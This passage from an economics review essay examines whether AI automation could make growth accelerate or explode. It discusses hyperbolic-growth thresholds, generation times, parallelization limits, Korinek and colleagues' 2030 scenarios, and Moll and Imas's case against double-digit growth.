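Investment has changed much more than productivity. Carollo and colleagues describe a surge in spending on data centres and the computers inside them. Demand for memory chips and other components has raised their prices enough to increase overall inflation. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but think most of the transition is still to come.

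This spending adds less to American output than its size suggests. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, have reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023. The increase equals more than 1% of GDP. Statisticians count an imported server as investment but subtract the same amount as an import, so the server adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to produce something.

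Federal Reserve economists (2026) suggested in July that the main thing to watch is whether AI's effects spread from investment to the labour market and productivity. Financial markets have reacted strongly to news about AI, but output and employment show few signs of a broad transformation.

One likely reason is that most firms use AI only lightly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains. The executives also linked the gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, not to lower costs, so forecasts based on cost savings may miss part of the effect.

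The official statistics may also miss some of it. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Their main model links AI to higher productivity, but the result is not robust to changes in the model.

### Which observations would distinguish the views

Several years of slightly faster growth would be consistent with almost every view of whether automation accelerates growth. In Zeira's model, automating half of labour's tasks raises growth by only about 0.6 percentage points over the following 25 years, which is less than the 0.8-point difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles. More spending on data centres wouldn't show which view is right either, because firms would invest heavily whether they expected a one-time gain or an acceleration.

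A slow decline in the labour share is equally uninformative, but a very fast one would be harder to attribute to market power or measurement. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the share falls by 15 percentage points by 2030, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. A fall that fast would be strong evidence of rapid automation, though growth could still level off once AI had taken over the tasks it could do.

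To distinguish a temporary boost from lasting feedback, economists would have to look at growth after AI use levels off. Growth should then slow if the gains come only from adoption, but keep rising if AI is increasing investment and research in ways that produce still more AI.

Machine workers that could sustain growth by themselves should raise capital's share along the supply chains for robots and computers. Output per unit of capital and real interest rates should also rise. Each sign can mislead on its own. A chip company with unusually high profits raises capital's share without replacing anyone, and heavy government borrowing can raise interest rates. All three rising together would be much harder to explain this way, especially if factories were also producing more with fewer people.

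Feedback through research should appear first in chips and software. The clearest sign would be accelerating progress while the number of human researchers stayed the same. It would also help to know how much computing the research used, since a company can speed up progress for a while by buying more chips. GDP statistics would show little of this at first, because the industries involved are small and their new products take time to reach other firms.

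If hard-to-automate tasks limit growth, wages should rise fastest in jobs that machines can't do, and AI's share of labour income should fall as AI labour multiplies. A steady share could mean that AI was taking over new tasks, but it could also mean that human and AI labour are easier to substitute for each other than estimates for past machines suggest.

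## How soon growth would speed up after the threshold is crossed

Once an economy crosses the threshold, such as AI doing 13% of labour's tasks in every sector, each round of feedback adds more than the one before. How soon growth speeds up depends on how long each round takes and how fast technology is improving at the start, so an economy could cross the threshold and see nothing unusual for generations.

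### Why the threshold doesn't give a date

For hyperbolic growth, the earlier formula for the date at which the equations reach infinity simplifies to

t* = 1 / [(p−1) × g₀]

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate of the accelerating quantity, and p−1 is how far the feedback is above the threshold. The growth rate doubles after half of this time has passed, and doubles again after half of the remaining time.

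Take the loop between capital and ideas. Suppose machines do all the research and firms have automated 55% of labour's tasks in production, which leaves a human exponent of 0.27. The strength of the loop, γ, is then 1/(3.1 × 0.27), or 1.19, so growth is hyperbolic. But p−1 is only 0.041. If ideas start out growing by 1.2% a year, the variable a in the proof (A^β) grows by 3.7%, and t* is about 650 years. Output growth starts at about 4% a year and takes more than three centuries to reach 8%. (This leaves out depreciation and any jump in research at the moment of automation.)

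Software improves much faster. If its efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, g₀ is about 110% a year in continuous terms. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, with a return to research of 1.2. The return is λ/β, where λ measures how well research can be done in parallel and β measures diminishing returns. In this case, p−1 is λ−β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, t* is 5.5 years. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.42, the return is still 1.2, but t* is 11 years. So even if we knew the return exactly, t* would be uncertain by a factor of two or more.

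### Simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues simulated how long their four-sector economy would take to explode after a one-off automation shock, in which AI takes over a given fraction of labour's tasks. The middle column gives the sum from their condition, which must exceed one for growth to be hyperbolic.

| Tasks that AI takes over | Sum of the four terms | Years until growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
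| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| All software research, 5% in other sectors | 1.33 | about 6 |

Going from 15% to 20% brings the explosion forward by seven years. The economy with fully automated software research explodes soonest, even though its sum is lower than in the 20% case. This is probably because software was already improving much faster than anything else, so fully automating software research puts most of the feedback where progress is quickest.

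These dates are probably too early. The simulation uses investment rates of 41% and 25%, which Davidson and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. With less investment, each gain in output would pay for fewer machines and chips, so the feedback would build up more slowly. The time it takes to automate 15% of tasks also has to be added to the 16 years.

### How long one round of feedback takes

Equations like these treat feedback as continuous, so an improvement starts to produce further improvements at once. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

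If every generation takes six months, 20 generations fit into ten years, and 20 finite improvements produce a finite result, however large each one is. If the generation time halves every time, from six months to three and then to six weeks, infinitely many generations fit into one year. The generation time has to fall quickly enough for this to happen in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 6/n months, ten generations take about 18 months and a hundred take about 31, but the total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would take forever.

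Ord also shows that feedback can make growth accelerate without making it hyperbolic. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, growth is double-exponential. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. In general, if dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range, so A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the integral is finite.

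For the economy, this argument is more relevant to how an acceleration ends than to when it begins. A loop that takes two years and raises output by half each time produces growth of 22% a year with no singularity. The generation time matters more for the simulated dates. Data centres take a year or two to build, and if each round of the hardware loop takes two years, only three rounds fit into six years. The six-year date is therefore plausible only if most of the acceleration comes from software.

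Adding researchers can't shorten the generation time indefinitely, because some experiments and discoveries have to wait for others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds this limit to the standard model as a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the ceiling. In a robot factory, for example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many improvements at once, but somebody has to develop the simulator first.

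If the ceiling rises as fast as research input, nothing changes. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

In the software example, suppose the ceiling limits research from the start, and each 1% improvement in software raises the ceiling by 0.9%. With λ at 1 and a return of 1.2, the ceiling delays t* from 5.5 years to almost 14. If each 1% improvement raises the ceiling by less than 0.83%, there is no explosion.

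A ceiling could also prevent the explosions in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. With AI doing 15% of the tasks in every sector, growth stays hyperbolic only if useful research input grows at least 87% as fast as total research input. With AI doing 20%, the minimum is 61%. Economies just above the threshold are therefore the most vulnerable to a ceiling.

Nobody knows how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks it has rarely been the main limit on human research, and expects a large one-time rise when AI takes over the research, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share their results directly. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem, to find out at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

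### Three scenarios for 2030

Growth can also reach double digits through AI adoption alone, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. Their model divides output into pieces of work, such as the review of one contract. Either a person or a machine does each piece, and the elasticity of substitution between pieces is 0.5. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. Work that a person does with AI's help still counts as labour, but when AI does a piece of work alone, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital, even if the firm saves little by switching.

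All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI involved in 1.4% of the work that people do.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's work that involves AI in 2030 | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | none | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Fraction of it that AI does alone | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated one | none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
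| **GDP growth in the year to January 2030** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The extreme scenario has faster AI than the modest one, but it also replaces more workers and creates no new tasks for them. Solving the model's equations for mixed cases separates these effects. The next table assumes displaced workers find new jobs at once and leaves out the small contribution of research.

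| Spread and power of AI | Replacement of workers and new tasks | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | 1.6% higher | 59% |
| Modest | Extreme | 3.5% higher | 58% |
| Extreme | Modest | 24% higher | 57% |
| Extreme | Extreme | 43% higher | 45% |

Most of the difference in GDP comes from how far AI spreads and how much it improves the work. The labour share falls steeply only if AI also replaces workers instead of helping them. Replacement raises GDP too, because it makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the return on it. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less growth than this. If the capital stock grew by less than about 1% for every 1% rise in the return, the average wage in the extreme scenario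 would fall instead of rising.

Unemployment depends mainly on how easily cognitive workers can move into other occupations. In normal times, only about one in five of those who find a new job leaves cognitive work. The extreme scenario assumes this move is about four times as hard because millions of people would be looking for the same jobs at once. GDP ends up 32% higher than without AI, rather than 43%, because so many people are out of work.

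Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but if their S-shaped adoption curves are extended to 2032, AI would take on another 13% of labour's work in 2029, 12% in 2030, 9% in 2031 and 5% in 2032. Growth would slow as the remaining cognitive work ran out, unless robots or automated research were driving growth by then.

On the same curves, AI passes 15% of labour's work in late 2028 in the extreme scenario, and is still at 12% in January 2030 in the substantial scenario. Even if AI had spread as far in hardware and software research as in the rest of the economy, a 16-year wait would put the simulated explosion in the mid-2040s.

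Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults about AI in August 2026. The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do more by 2030 than the substantial scenario assumes, but to replace fewer workers. When the typical answers are used in the model, GDP is about 8% higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

### Moll and Imas's argument

Moll and Imas made their case against double-digit growth in response to predictions from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10–15% annual growth, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of an economy that doubles within a year during the 2030s. Moll and Imas's claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years.

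Growth rates are easy to underestimate, so it helps to ask how much richer people expect to be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a good argument against 15 years of double-digit growth, but a much weaker one against growth reaching double digits by the end of that period. Suppose output doubles in 15 years and growth starts at 2%. Growth must then reach 7.5% by the end if it rises by the same amount each year, or almost 15% if it rises hyperbolically. Moll and Imas themselves note that a slow start requires faster growth later. So someone who finds a doubling believable and a tenfold increase absurd could still expect double-digit growth in the early 2040s without contradiction.

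Next, they accept that standard theory allows an explosion if capital can replace labour, and ask whether the real economy meets the conditions for one. They list five that they think must all hold:

- automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy;
- people go on spending heavily on the things that machines produce;
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain;
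- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

They add that GDP may not record all of AI's benefits, so people's lives could improve faster than the statistics suggest.

Finally, they suggest why so many people in the industry expect more. AI researchers see their own work changing quickly and may assume that other work will change as fast. Some may also have an interest in believing the forecast, or be too attracted to the mathematics of growth theory. These biases might explain the forecast if it is wrong, but they aren't evidence that it is.

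### Do all five conditions have to hold?

In the models, automation has to be fast but doesn't have to reach the whole economy. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15% even though AI does no physical work. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a similar result from a separate model, GATE, in which growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth above 30% in GATE, AI has to automate roughly 50–70% of these tasks.

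The condition on speed is much harder to meet. The extreme scenario requires AI's share of labour's work to rise more than twentyfold in three and a half years. By 2030, people would have to use AI for 60% of the work it can do, up from an estimated 10% in mid-2026. Earlier technologies spread far more slowly, and in late 2025 only 18% of American firms used AI. In the substantial scenario, AI's share of work still rises ninefold, and growth reaches 5.4%, close to the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. Their forecast is therefore consistent with the models, and the dispute is over how quickly firms will hand work to AI.

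The condition about spending is another case of the weak-link problem. If people buy only a little more of whatever machines make cheap, further price cuts matter less and less. Quiggin first made this point in a 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's book about the singularity, and returned to it in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), his response to the discussion of Moll and Imas's article.

But the models already include this effect, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model and about 0.6 in GATE's default settings. Growth can still reach double digits for a time because AI keeps taking over new tasks. This effect slows growth more once AI has no new tasks to take over, as in Jones and Tonetti's scenario where people always do 3% of tasks.

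The models cover in much less detail who would buy the output. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Diane Coyle objects that almost all economic studies of AI concentrate on its potential to raise productivity, and few examine what the extra productivity would be for. Coyle argues that new technology creates growth by meeting people's needs and wants. She was responding to Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. In their extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Owners of capital would therefore have to buy or invest nearly all of the extra output, unless governments redistributed it.

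Korinek and colleagues state that their model can't show a slump in which job losses reduce spending and cause further job losses. Such a slump would be most likely in the extreme scenario, which has 12% unemployment. The model therefore doesn't address Moll and Imas's third condition, which is a reason to doubt the 15% figure.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, work out what AI companies must expect if their spending plans are rational. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, the plans imply a productivity boom of about 170% in the AI sector and a rise in GDP of between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. Windfall Trust considers the lowest figure the most useful because the higher ones depend on further, speculative booms. Five points would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios. These figures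 reflect what investors believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

None of the models includes cyberattacks. A constant level of damage from attacks would make the economy poorer but wouldn't slow its growth for long. To bring growth down from 15% to 10%, attacks would have to destroy about an additional 4% of output every year, on top of the damage they were already doing. A single disaster could do that for a year or two, but only steadily worsening attacks could do it for a decade.

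A short period of very fast growth doesn't require the condition about research, since faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues note, however, that the productivity gains they assume already include, in a sense, AI's effect on its own improvement. Explosive research is essential only for keeping growth in double digits after adoption slows. Moll and Imas are therefore right that sustaining double-digit growth needs several unusual things to happen together, but one or two years of double-digit growth would need fewer than they suggest.

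### Disagreement about the delay

Most economists share Moll and Imas's expectations. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI made extremely rapid progress by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports some of their reasons. Money spent on data centres doesn't raise GDP much until productivity improves, ageing populations and trade wars could offset part of the gain, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The growth record is less decisive than it sounds, because no economy has ever been able to add workers by building them.

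Nearly all the variation in the survey's forecasts comes from differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Differences over AI's future abilities account for only 5.2%, a finding highlighted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, makes a similar observation about the debate over AI's dangers. Many of the less worried people in that debate now expect highly capable AI within a few years, or think it has already arrived, but believe it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Cotra proposes measuring this delay by how many years of normal progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics AI could produce in one calendar year.

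*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, they would win in the bet's final year, with GDP per person growing by about 16%.

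At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20%, and Moll's side for anyone who puts it lower. The break-even probability is probably somewhat higher, because MacAskill's side would be paid in a much richer country, where an extra dollar might matter less. By taking the bet, Moll shows that he considers explosive growth by 2033 unlikely, but he could have accepted these odds whether he gave it a one-in-ten chance or thought it almost impossible.
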